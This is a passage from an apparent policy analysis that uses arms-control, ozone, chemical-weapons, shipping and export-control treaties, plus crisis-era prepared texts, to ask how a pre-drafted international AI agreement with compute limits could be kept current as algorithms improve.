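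Defenders of the older reading argued that the word "currently" showed that Article II merely listed the components of the time. Article V would then cover any device that performed the same function, unless it was based at a fixed site on land. Statement D still had a purpose on this reading, because it dealt with new devices at those fixed sites. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, rejected the new interpretation, as did Senator Sam Nunn, who studied the negotiating record and published a long analysis in 1987. The administration said it would keep its programme within the older reading as a matter of policy, and Congress attached conditions to the money for tests. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading.

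The text better supports the older reading, since "currently" is an odd word to use in a closed list. But Statement D left room for the dispute by providing for talks on new systems without spelling out what each side could do with them in the meantime. An AI agreement that promised consultation on new training methods would have the same defect unless it also stated whether developers may use a new method before the parties have agreed.

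The treaty ended instead because it bound only two countries and could not limit the missiles of others. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, the United States and four successor states agreed in 1997 on who would inherit the Soviet role, but that agreement never took effect. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required. Finke quotes Bush's complaint that the treaty hindered defence against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

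### Two blocs and then one

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed by 22 states in November 1990, was a bargain between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Article II divided the states into two "groups of States Parties" according to the old alliance treaties they had signed. Article IV gave each group the same ceilings between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

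The Warsaw Pact dissolved on 1 July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, both before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had entered into force. The treaty's weapons limits could still be used because the members of each group of states could divide the group's total among themselves. In May 1992, eight successor states met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet share. The parties then destroyed tens of thousands of weapons under the treaty, with inspectors watching.

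The definition of the groups caused more lasting trouble. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, their tanks still counted towards the eastern total. The parties signed an adapted treaty at Istanbul in November 1999, which replaced the limits on the two blocs with ceilings for each country and territory. It never entered into force because NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn troops from Georgia and Moldova, as Russia had promised at the same meeting. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and left in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty.

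An adequate fix existed within nine years of signature, but a dispute over troops, which had little to do with the ceilings, kept it from being used.

### Drafting or politics

One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether the negotiators, with what they knew then, could have written a better text that every necessary party would have signed. The gas declaration is the clearest case in which they could have. The broad wording of 1925 required no chemistry that was unknown in 1899, and states at the 1899 conference accepted a general ban on poison anyway. The European treaty could have set ceilings by country from the start, though its negotiators had a mandate to balance two alliances. Statement D could have included a clear interim rule, but the later argument over the negotiating record makes it doubtful that both sides would have accepted one.

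Cruisers and MIRVs are different, because the negotiators knew about them and left them without an effective limit. In both cases the omission protected something one party valued. Britain wanted cruisers to patrol its empire, and the United States was reluctant to give up its lead in MIRVs. Submarines similarly escaped restriction in 1922 because France and Italy relied on them.

This weakens the case for early drafting somewhat. Researchers can close a gap in a draft without facing a navy's objections, but governments may reopen it when they take over the text. The clauses most at risk are probably those that would take away an advantage a leading state already has, such as MIRI's restrictions on research into better training methods. Early drafters can at least record why a clause matters and what depends on it, so that officials who remove it during a crisis know what else they have to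 change.

Five cases can't show how often treaties go out of date. Historians write about these because something went wrong, whereas a treaty whose parties update its numbers attracts less attention. All five cases also concern weapons, which governments buy and control, while private companies build most advanced AI. And separating drafting problems from political ones involves guessing what states would have signed.

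The intervals in the table are also a poor guide to AI because AI advances faster. Minuteman III raised the number of warheads per silo from one to three, and Poseidon put about ten in a submarine tube. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI uses, a fixed compute limit weakens as much in one year as the silo limit did with Minuteman III. In a little over two years, it weakens as much as a launcher limit would if the number of warheads per launcher rose tenfold. The Washington treaty scheduled its technical review for eight years after entry into force. In eight years at the same rate, an AI developer could get about 6,500 times as much out of the same permitted computation.

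## How treaties change their technical parts without a new treaty

Some treaties can update their technical parts without waiting eight years for a review. They keep their general duties fixed and let the parties change numbers, lists or technical rules by a quicker procedure than amendment. The ozone, chemical weapons and shipping treaties each do this in a different way. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls, also has an easy procedure on paper, but some of its updates have stalled since 2022.

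### The ozone framework and its protocol

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the part of the atmosphere that filters out dangerous ultraviolet light. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions, with specific duties added later in agreements called protocols. The convention dealt mainly with research, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's history *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012). Scientists had just found severe thinning of the layer over Antarctica but had not yet proved that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were causing it.

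Two months after the negotiations ended, UNEP's governing council asked for a protocol on CFCs by 1987. Twenty-four countries signed one in Montreal in September 1987, 30 months after the convention. Industry's change of position helped a great deal. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, began to support global limits.

The climate treaties followed the same model much more slowly. Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. Its Kyoto Protocol, which set numerical limits on the emissions of industrialised countries, followed in December 1997 and took effect only in February 2005. The framework gives governments a permanent place to negotiate, but they still have to agree on each protocol. A protocol is legally a new treaty, so a state can accept the framework and refuse any protocol that follows.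 The United States joined the convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that still wanted to buy CFCs had a reason to join. UNEP credits these rules with helping to make the protocol the first treaty that every country joined.

### Adjustments that bind every party

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume, as a percentage of its own level in a base year. Article 2 lets the parties change those percentages and dates by adjustment. Expert panels begin the process by reviewing the science and the available substitutes, which they do at least every four years. The secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will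 decide on it. If the parties can't reach consensus at the meeting, two-thirds of those voting may adopt the change, provided that they include a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. The decision takes effect six months after the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies the parties.

An adjustment binds every party, and no parliament has to ratify it. The text contains no opt-out, so a state that could not accept an adjustment would have to leave the protocol.

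Originally, in 1987, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. UNEP says this gave the largest users undue power, and in 1990 the parties replaced it with the separate majorities of developing and developed countries.

Parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and the early ones made the protocol's limits much stricter. In 1987, developed countries had agreed only to halve their consumption of CFCs by 1998, as *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* recounts. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) moved the 50% cut forward to 1995, added an 85% cut by 1997, and ended consumption by 2000, apart from an allowance for developing countries' needs. It also committed the parties to review the schedule in 1992, with the aim of speeding it up. UNEP's *Adjustments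 agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) then required a 75% cut by 1994 and an end to consumption by 1996. The 1987 text had required only a freeze on halons, which are chemicals for fighting fires, but in 1992 the parties agreed to end halon use in developed countries by 1994.

At the London meeting of 1990, the same governments adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same subject, so the two procedures can be compared closely. The adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which brought further chemicals under control and set up a fund for developing countries, needed ratification. It took effect on 10 August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's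 *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). By July 1993, only 65 parties had ratified it, and it did not bind the others.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which is slower, so the parties needed the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons. An AI agreement built the same way could lower its compute threshold by adjustment but would need an amendment to cover inference.

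No one has tested the power to outvote a reluctant state either. UNEP reported in 2012 that the parties had adopted every decision by consensus. Conditions also favoured adjustment, since industry found substitutes faster than the 1987 negotiators had expected, and each tightening cost less than governments had feared.

### A ban that does not depend on its lists

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in a quantity that fits that purpose. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, points out that a chemical meant as a weapon therefore falls under the ban whether or not the convention lists it. This includes new chemicals, whereas the 1899 gas declaration applied only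 to projectiles and so did not cover chlorine released from cylinders.

The convention's Annex on Chemicals lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must routinely declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls and covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out one procedure for amending the treaty and another for changing its annexes. An amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the parties support it. A majority of all parties must then vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment.

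Changes to the schedules take a shorter route:

1. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected member states, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it.
3. The recommendation stands if no party objects within another 90 days.
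4. If anyone objects, the Conference of all parties decides at its next session. It can do so by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.
5. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

The parties first used this to change the schedules after someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The convention already banned the use of Novichoks as weapons, but they were not on any schedule, so the routine controls on scheduled chemicals did not apply.

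The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them on 16 October 2018, according to the decision published by the Government of Canada. The Director-General finished the evaluation on 14 December, one day before the deadline. The proposal was not approved by default, and it went to the Conference along with a separate Russian proposal. The Conference adopted both in November 2019. China Daily reported that Fernando Arias, the Director-General, said it was the first update of the annex in the convention's history. The new entries took effect in June 2020, nearly 20 months after the proposal and 27 months after the attack.

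This was slow, but the delay left a gap only in the routine checks, not in the prohibition. That is the main advantage of defining a ban by purpose and using lists for inspection. An AI agreement could have the same structure, with a general ban on a kind of system and an annex of thresholds that trigger oversight. Purpose would be a poor test for AI, though, because a developer may build a dangerous system with harmless intentions, whereas a government that stockpiles nerve agent knows what it is for. The ban would have to depend on what a system can do, and the difficulty of judging that led drafters to measure compute instead.

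States also kept some technical matters out of the easier procedure. They need a full amendment to change parts of the annex on confidentiality or the rules for challenge inspections, in which one party demands a search of another's territory at short notice. Governments negotiating about AI would probably be just as protective of rules on access to models and data centres, so those rules could be the hardest to update, even if the thresholds were easy to change.

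### Silence as consent at sea

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) was hard to keep current when it lacked such a procedure. Governments adopted the first version in 1914 after the loss of the *Titanic*, and replaced it in 1929, 1948 and 1960. UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention* explains that they intended to update the 1960 text through periodic amendments, but the amendment procedure worked badly. An amendment took effect only when two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) notes that this usually required more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to come into force. The number rose as more countries joined, which made the treaty harder to update.

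Governments solved the problem in November 1974 with a new convention that counts silence as acceptance rather than refusal, a procedure lawyers call tacit acceptance. Under Article VIII, IMO circulates a proposed change to the technical annex at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties may take part, and two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change and set a date, at least one year later, on which it counts as accepted. Governments can block it only if, by that date, more than a third of the parties object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, the change takes effect six months after the acceptance date.

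A state that objects in time is not bound by the change, even if every other state adopts it. This is tolerable in shipping, because one country's older lifeboats do not make other countries' ships less safe. But if a state with a large share of the world's chips could opt out of a limit on AI training, the limit would do little for the others, who might then drop it too.

The rules imply a minimum of 18 months between adoption and effect. The fastest SOLAS amendments come close to this minimum, according to dates from i-law, a legal database. Amendments adopted in May 2018 took effect on 1 January 2020, after about 19 months. Amendments adopted in May 2016 took effect on the same day, after 43 months. Having several changes take effect at once helps shipowners and shipyards, but it uses up much of the time that tacit acceptance saves.

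The older rule still applies to IMO's own founding convention. In December 2021, members adopted amendments that would enlarge IMO's governing council from 40 seats to 52. The amendments need acceptance by two-thirds of the members, and i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* still listed them as not in force in mid-2026. The comparison with SOLAS is not entirely fair, because council seats are a more political matter than safety rules on fire doors.

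The 1974 SOLAS convention, which introduced a quicker way to amend the treaty's technical rules, came into force in May 1980, five and a half years after governments adopted it. Adding a quick procedure to a treaty that lacks one means going through the slow procedure first, so drafters of AI agreements have good reason to include a quick one in the original text.

### Export-control lists after 2022

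The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 as the successor to the committee through which Western states had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members, which include the United States and Russia but not China, keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement is not legally binding, so changes to the lists need no international ratification, and each member applies them through its own export law. Members review the lists every year and change them only by consensus.

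This worked fairly well for a time. In December 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members still agreed on new controls for supersonic flight technology and updated the entry on high-performance computers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). After that, more important additions became difficult. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that a Russian veto blocked several while smaller updates continued. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) is consistent with this. Members clarified entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

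Other members bypassed the veto by adopting national control lists. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, names seven EU countries that adopted such lists for emerging technologies, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. These lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In 2024 the United States and its allies also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" arrangement that would exclude Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

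The European Union found a legal way to do something similar. EU law lets the European Commission update the common list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in bodies such as Wassenaar. According to Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), the Commission counted the blocked items as such commitments, although Wassenaar had never listed them. According to the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 8.9.2025* (2025), member states confirmed on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted the additional items.

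The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, then had two months to object. The list took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the member states' confirmation. It includes quantum computers and some of the machines that print circuits on chips. The EU procedure is a kind of tacit acceptance, and it worked quickly because the states involved already agreed. But the whole process took about 22 months from the Commission's proposal of this route in January 2024, and the list binds only exporters in the EU.

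### Speed, vetoes and dissent

The table counts from the formal proposal where the rules require advance notice, so the ozone and SOLAS figures include six months for that.

| Procedure | Months until a change takes effect | Who can block it | Are unwilling states bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | 14 to 16 (1990 and 1992) | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | Yes |
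| Montreal Protocol, amendment | About 31 (London, 1990) | Each state, for itself | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Nearly 20 (Novichoks) | More than a third of those voting at the Conference | Yes |
| SOLAS, tacit acceptance | 25 or more | More than a third of parties, or owners of half the world's tonnage | Not if they object in time |
| Framework convention and new protocol | 45 from convention to protocol in force (ozone) | Each state, for itself | No |
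| Wassenaar lists | About 12 if all agree | Any one of 42 members | No legal duty on anyone |

Removing ratification saved the most time, including 17 months at London in 1990. But Wassenaar needs no treaty ratification either, and one member can still hold up an addition indefinitely. The ozone, chemical weapons and shipping procedures keep a single state from blocking a change, either by allowing a vote or by requiring a minimum number of objections. Such a rule probably helps even when nobody uses it, since a state that expects to lose a vote has more reason to bargain. The Novichok decision may be an example, because Russia could not have stopped it alone, and it obtained an addition of its own on the same day.

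It is much less clear that a rule of this kind would hold a leading AI power to a limit it opposed. A government that loses a vote can withdraw, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol never learned whether one would. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by letting its council act only when the United States and China agree, but either country can then block a change, as any of the 42 members of Wassenaar can.

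None of these procedures has had to keep pace with AI. If developers get three times as much out of each permitted operation every year, as MIRI assumes, they would get about 3.6 times as much by the time a 14-month adjustment took effect. They would get about six times as much over the 20 months that the Novichok listing took, and nearly ten times as much over 25 months, the fastest SOLAS case. Drafters can allow for some of this by proposing a lower number than they want at the time, but they would be guessing at the rate of improvement.

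The ozone parties also had something easier to regulate. A tonne of CFCs released in 2000 did about as much harm as a tonne released in 1990, so each tighter limit meant less harm. The parties to an AI agreement would have to lower a compute limit every year just to keep it equally strict, and lower it further to make it stricter.

Existing treaties offer some ways to save time. The London adjustments of 1990 fixed steps for 1995, 1997 and 2000 in one decision, and required an early review. An AI agreement could schedule cuts to a compute limit in the same way, with an early review in case the forecast behind them proved wrong. The chemical weapons procedure could also run much faster than it did for Novichoks. The Director-General and the Council may finish before their deadlines, and the Council can recommend that a change take effect sooner than the usual 180 days after approval. Only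 the 90-day objection period is fixed. An uncontested change could therefore take effect in a little over three months, during which the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about a quarter. But the parties have never changed the schedules that quickly, and a single objection would send the proposal to a Conference that normally meets once a year.

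## Texts prepared before a crisis, and how well they fitted

Quick procedures for changing a treaty help only once states have a treaty. Before that, governments have to decide in a hurry which parts of a pre-drafted agreement to keep. The closest precedents are two conventions on nuclear accidents, the partial ban on nuclear tests, the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) and an American plan to rescue banks.

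| Prepared text | Date | Shock | Adoption | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on nuclear accidents | January 1984 and January 1985 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months after the shock | Advice for neighbouring countries became duties open to all |
| Western draft of a partial test ban | August 1962 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | About 9 months after the shock | Little in scope |
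| Proposals to phase down HFCs | From 2009 | None | October 2016 | Separate timetables for developing countries |
| US Treasury bank plan | April 2008 | Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | 18 days after the shock | Buying bank shares replaced buying bad assets |

### From guidelines to conventions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, had worked on accident rules for more than twenty years before Chernobyl. In 1963 it concluded an agreement on emergency help with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Its members then asked for more such agreements, so experts wrote model texts, which the IAEA circulated as guidance in June 1967.

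The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States revived interest in international rules for nuclear accidents. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Other countries saw the value of a binding treaty but expected it to take a long time, so they settled for advisory texts that negotiators might use later. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) covered help after an accident, and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered warnings to neighbouring countries.

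Countries could copy the guidelines into agreements with their neighbours, and a country in trouble could agree to the assistance terms on the spot with whoever offered help. Take-up was uneven. In *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, the IAEA officials Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh complained in 1986 that guidance tends to go unused because people assume they will never need it.

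The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not promptly tell the IAEA or its members. According to *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, this delay was part of the reason for the new treaties, and most members now wanted the guidelines to be binding. On 21 May the IAEA's board ordered two draft treaties and told the drafters to take the guidelines into account. Experts from 62 states began work in Vienna on 21 July and finished a week after their planned date of 8 August. The IAEA's members adopted both treaties on 26 September, five months after the accident. The treaty on notification took effect a month later and the one on assistance in February 1987.

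The conventions kept much of the wording of the earlier guidelines. Under the 1985 guidelines, countries should report an event if radioactive material has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification convention, reproduced in IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), uses nearly the same test. The facts to report in both texts include the accident's nature and time, the character of the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures. The convention adds the assumed cause, the likely chemical form of the material and a forecast of the release. In the assistance convention, as in the 1984 guidelines, the country that asks for help keeps overall control, while the helpers' leader directs their staff and equipment.

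The 1985 guidelines advised a country to alert a neighbouring state if a plant's emergency planning zone extended across the border. Fallout from Chernobyl reached countries that did not border the Soviet Union, so the convention requires a country to notify every state that is or may be physically affected, either directly or through the IAEA, which passes the warning on. The guidelines also advised countries to keep the information they received confidential, but the convention lets them use it freely unless the sender marks it as confidential.

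States committed to much less on assistance. The guidelines had stated that nobody was obliged to help. The convention requires a state that receives a request to decide promptly and reply, but it may refuse.

The hardest dispute concerned accidents with nuclear weapons, which the guidelines had not addressed. Iran proposed covering weapons and weapon tests explicitly. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any explicit or implicit reference to them. The chairman resolved the dispute with a new Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not cover. The American, Soviet, Chinese and British experts then indicated that their governments would do so.

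Italy objected instead to the discretion states had over whether to report. A state has to report only if it judges that the release may cross a border and matter for safety elsewhere, and the government making that judgment has the most reason to keep quiet. Neither the guidelines nor the convention gives a radiation level at which the duty begins. A fixed level could have gone out of date, but without one the decision depends on that government's judgment.

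The same disaster produced other agreements much more slowly. GAO points out that the 1986 conventions do nothing to prevent accidents. States adopted a convention on reactor safety only in 1994, and its duties are partly non-binding. Reform of the rules on compensation lasted from 1988 to 2004. Lack of preparation can't fully explain the delay, because experts had written safety codes for reactors long before 1986. A government that promises to warn others has little to do until it has an accident, whereas safety rules affect how it runs its power stations every day. A cap on AI training would restrict the leading states much more than a duty to report accidents, so they would probably take longer to accept one than the five months needed in 1986.

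### Two drafts of a test ban

In April 1959 Britain and the United States proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the sea as a first step towards a complete ban. On 27 August 1962 they presented two full draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva. One banned all tests and provided for international supervision. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, and required no on-site inspection. The next day the American delegate said that the United States would sign either one as soon as negotiators agreed on it, according to the conference record (ENDC, the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament).

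The Soviet Union had refused by then. NZPA-Reuter's *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* reported the refusal on the day the drafts appeared. The Soviet Union was testing in the atmosphere, and newspapers had counted eight explosions in that series.

The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962. Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963) attributes the treaty to the fear that the crisis caused. The three governments agreed on the text on 25 July 1963 after ten days of talks in Moscow and signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. It banned tests in the same three environments as the partial draft of 1962. In Moscow, the Western delegates again failed to win Soviet consent to on-site inspection, so the treaty allowed most underground tests and banned only those that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

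The Soviet Union thus accepted the scope it had rejected eleven months earlier, in 1962. The missile crisis probably contributed, but agreement came nine months after it, which is a long time for a crisis window, and the governments had been discussing a ban for years. DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty* counts eight years of effort and attributes the delay to the difficulty of verification and to East-West differences over security.

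The two drafts required different amounts of verification, and the one that required less became law. This suggests that drafters of AI agreements should prepare a weaker version alongside the text they want. A treaty that needs inspectors inside data centres could have a companion that relies on what states can observe from outside. But a weaker treaty also restricts less. Underground testing continued for decades, and states did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996.

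### Hydrofluorocarbons and the missing crisis

HFCs replaced the gases that damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Wilkinson and colleagues say the American-led draft, their model for an off-the-shelf text, made the Kigali Amendment quicker to conclude.

The history supports only part of this. A group of small island states, and separately the United States, Canada and Mexico, proposed amendments in 2009. The North American governments kept submitting revised versions for years, while India and others resisted. The draft was under negotiation the whole time, and no single shock brought it into use. Wilkinson and colleagues don't compare the draft with the final text, so we can't tell from their account how much time it saved.

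The parties kept the central idea of cutting HFCs in steps from a baseline, as they already did with other chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. The timetable changed more. The early North American proposals had one schedule for all developing countries, whereas the Kigali Amendment has two, with later dates for a group that includes India and several Gulf states. Wilkinson and colleagues think it helped that countries could also meet informally to explore positions without committing to them.

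### The bank plan that changed within weeks

After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, US Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a short emergency plan that became known as "break the glass". Their main proposal was for the government to buy about $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks, mostly through auctions. They also listed alternatives, including putting government capital directly into banks.

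Lehman Brothers, a much larger investment bank, failed on 15 September. Five days later, the Treasury asked Congress for authority to buy troubled assets. The House of Representatives voted down a first bill, but on 3 October Congress passed a revised one and the president signed it. The law allowed the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion.

On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would use $250 billion of this money to buy shares in banks. Mortgage assets were difficult to price, auctions would take time to organise, and a given sum strengthened a bank more if spent on its shares than on its assets. The planned auctions never took place.

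The government could change course without a new law because the act defined troubled assets broadly. The definition covered mortgages and securities based on them, as well as any other financial instrument that the Treasury secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, considered it necessary to buy for the stability of financial markets. Bank shares qualified under this second category.

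Of the four cases, this one shows most clearly that a prepared text can be wrong about the method and still be useful. The officials had planned asset purchases, which the government abandoned eleven days after the law passed, but the legal power was wide enough to cover the replacement. An AI agreement could give its international body a similar power to regulate activities that the drafters had not listed, such as inference. States are less likely to grant this than Congress was. Congress could question the Treasury secretary, amend the act or refuse further money, and even so, legislators who had voted for asset purchases saw the money spent on something else. A state that disliked an international body's decision might have no remedy except to leave.

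The wider response also relied on existing institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues credit central banks and finance ministries for the speed of the rescue. The Financial Stability Board took over from an earlier forum. But poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence on the new rules, because the bodies that wrote them consisted mainly of rich countries.

### Two crises that produced less

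Wilkinson and colleagues contrast the financial crisis with the COVID-19 pandemic and the WannaCry attack of May 2017. WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In England it affected more than a third of the National Health Service's hospital and care trusts, at a cost of £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the spread by registering an internet address.

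Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, which coordinated the response to WannaCry with private companies, and the government later centralised its arrangements for such attacks. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. There was, however, a prepared text, a set of voluntary norms for states' behaviour online that a group of government experts at the United Nations had agreed in 2015. WannaCry helped to clarify that attacks on hospitals are unacceptable. States later reaffirmed the norms but left them voluntary, whereas after Chernobyl they turned voluntary guidelines into treaties within months.

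COVID-19 was far worse, though the international procedures for responding were far more developed. The World Health Organization (WHO) used its existing procedure to declare an international emergency in January 2020, and it issued a plan and regular reports. Governments still responded differently, from Sweden's voluntary measures to China's strict quarantines, and competed for vaccines. Officially reported deaths exceed 7 million, and estimates of all excess deaths run from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began, and its provisions on finance and fair access to vaccines remain weak or non-binding.

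Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all major powers alike, has a clear cause, falls in a field with trusted experts and occurs when an institution is already in place. They expect little from crises in which governments can blame one country. Chernobyl met most of these conditions, but it led to new rules even though the Soviet Union was clearly to blame. Anger at Soviet silence about the explosion helped to produce the notification convention. Blame may do less damage when the accused government accepts the cause and has its own reasons to join the remedy, as the Soviet Union did in 1986. China's position on the origin of COVID-19 was very different.

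The list also rests on three cases, which Wilkinson and colleagues chose for their variety and studied through documents and interviews. The list is a reasonable set of hypotheses for an AI crisis. A trusted institution would not be hard to arrange in advance, unlike harm to both the United States and China.

### Duties, institutions and numbers

In all four cases, the purpose of the prepared text changed least. States still wanted to be warned of accidents, to stop fallout, to reduce HFCs and to steady the banks. Definitions lasted when they described an effect, such as a release that could matter for another country's safety. The American law worked because it defined part of its scope by purpose. Provisions about who had to act, how and by when needed more revision.

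Existing institutions mattered as much as wording. The IAEA could call a meeting of 62 states within three months of the accident, and warnings under the convention could go through it from the first day. The ozone parties already had a protocol with lists, expert panels and a fund. Under MIRI's draft, the parties would have to create the Coalition Technical Body and train its inspectors during the crisis, although national AI safety institutes could supply some staff.

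These cases are much less informative about numbers, which are the part of an AI draft most likely to go out of date. The nuclear conventions contain no radiation threshold, and the test ban prohibits every explosion in the environments it covers. The bank plan's figure rose from $500 billion to $700 billion, but it was a budget and did not determine who had to obey. Only the HFC case involved numerical limits on what countries could do, and its negotiators changed the timetables.

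The texts were also fairly new when governments used them. The bank plan was under six months old and the test-ban draft less than a year old. The guidelines on nuclear accidents were 15 and 27 months old, but they covered an industry whose reactors last for decades. A compute limit would weaken considerably over the same period.

Governments or their nominated experts wrote most of these texts, and the Treasury plan came from the department that would carry it out. An outside institute such as MIRI has more freedom to write what it thinks necessary, but officials who had never worked on its draft would have to learn, check and defend it during the crisis. None of the four cases is an example of officials doing this with an outside draft.

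The larger difficulty is that unused drafts leave few traces. Historians can find the origins of a treaty that states adopted, but a plan for a crisis that never came may stay in a ministry's files. Two failures here are known only because negotiators later returned to the subject. The IAEA's model agreements of 1967 did not lead to a general treaty, and the experts of 1983 wrote new terms. Negotiators passed over the complete test ban of 1962 for its weaker companion. The HFC amendment is the only stored draft that Wilkinson and colleagues name. Without a count of the others, nobody can say whether prepared texts usually get used or whether these four are exceptions.

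## How fast a limit on training compute loses its meaning

How long a pre-drafted compute limit stays useful depends largely on how fast the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. MIRI assumes that it falls about threefold a year, but published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to about 20-fold.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

The main source is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues gathered test results for more than 400 language models, and 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023, came with enough detail to use. Each test measured how well a model predicts text, such as Wikipedia articles. The researchers began with a scaling law, a known regularity by which a model's error shrinks as developers add parameters and training data, and added time to it:

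error = (A / N^a) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^b) × e^(−qt)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is the date in years. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. If p and q are above zero, a model of the same size trained on the same amount of data makes fewer errors at a later date. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so we can also use the constants to calculate how much less compute a later developer needs to reach the same error.

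Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and kept one that did well at predicting results they had left out. In that version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year (interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to threefold.

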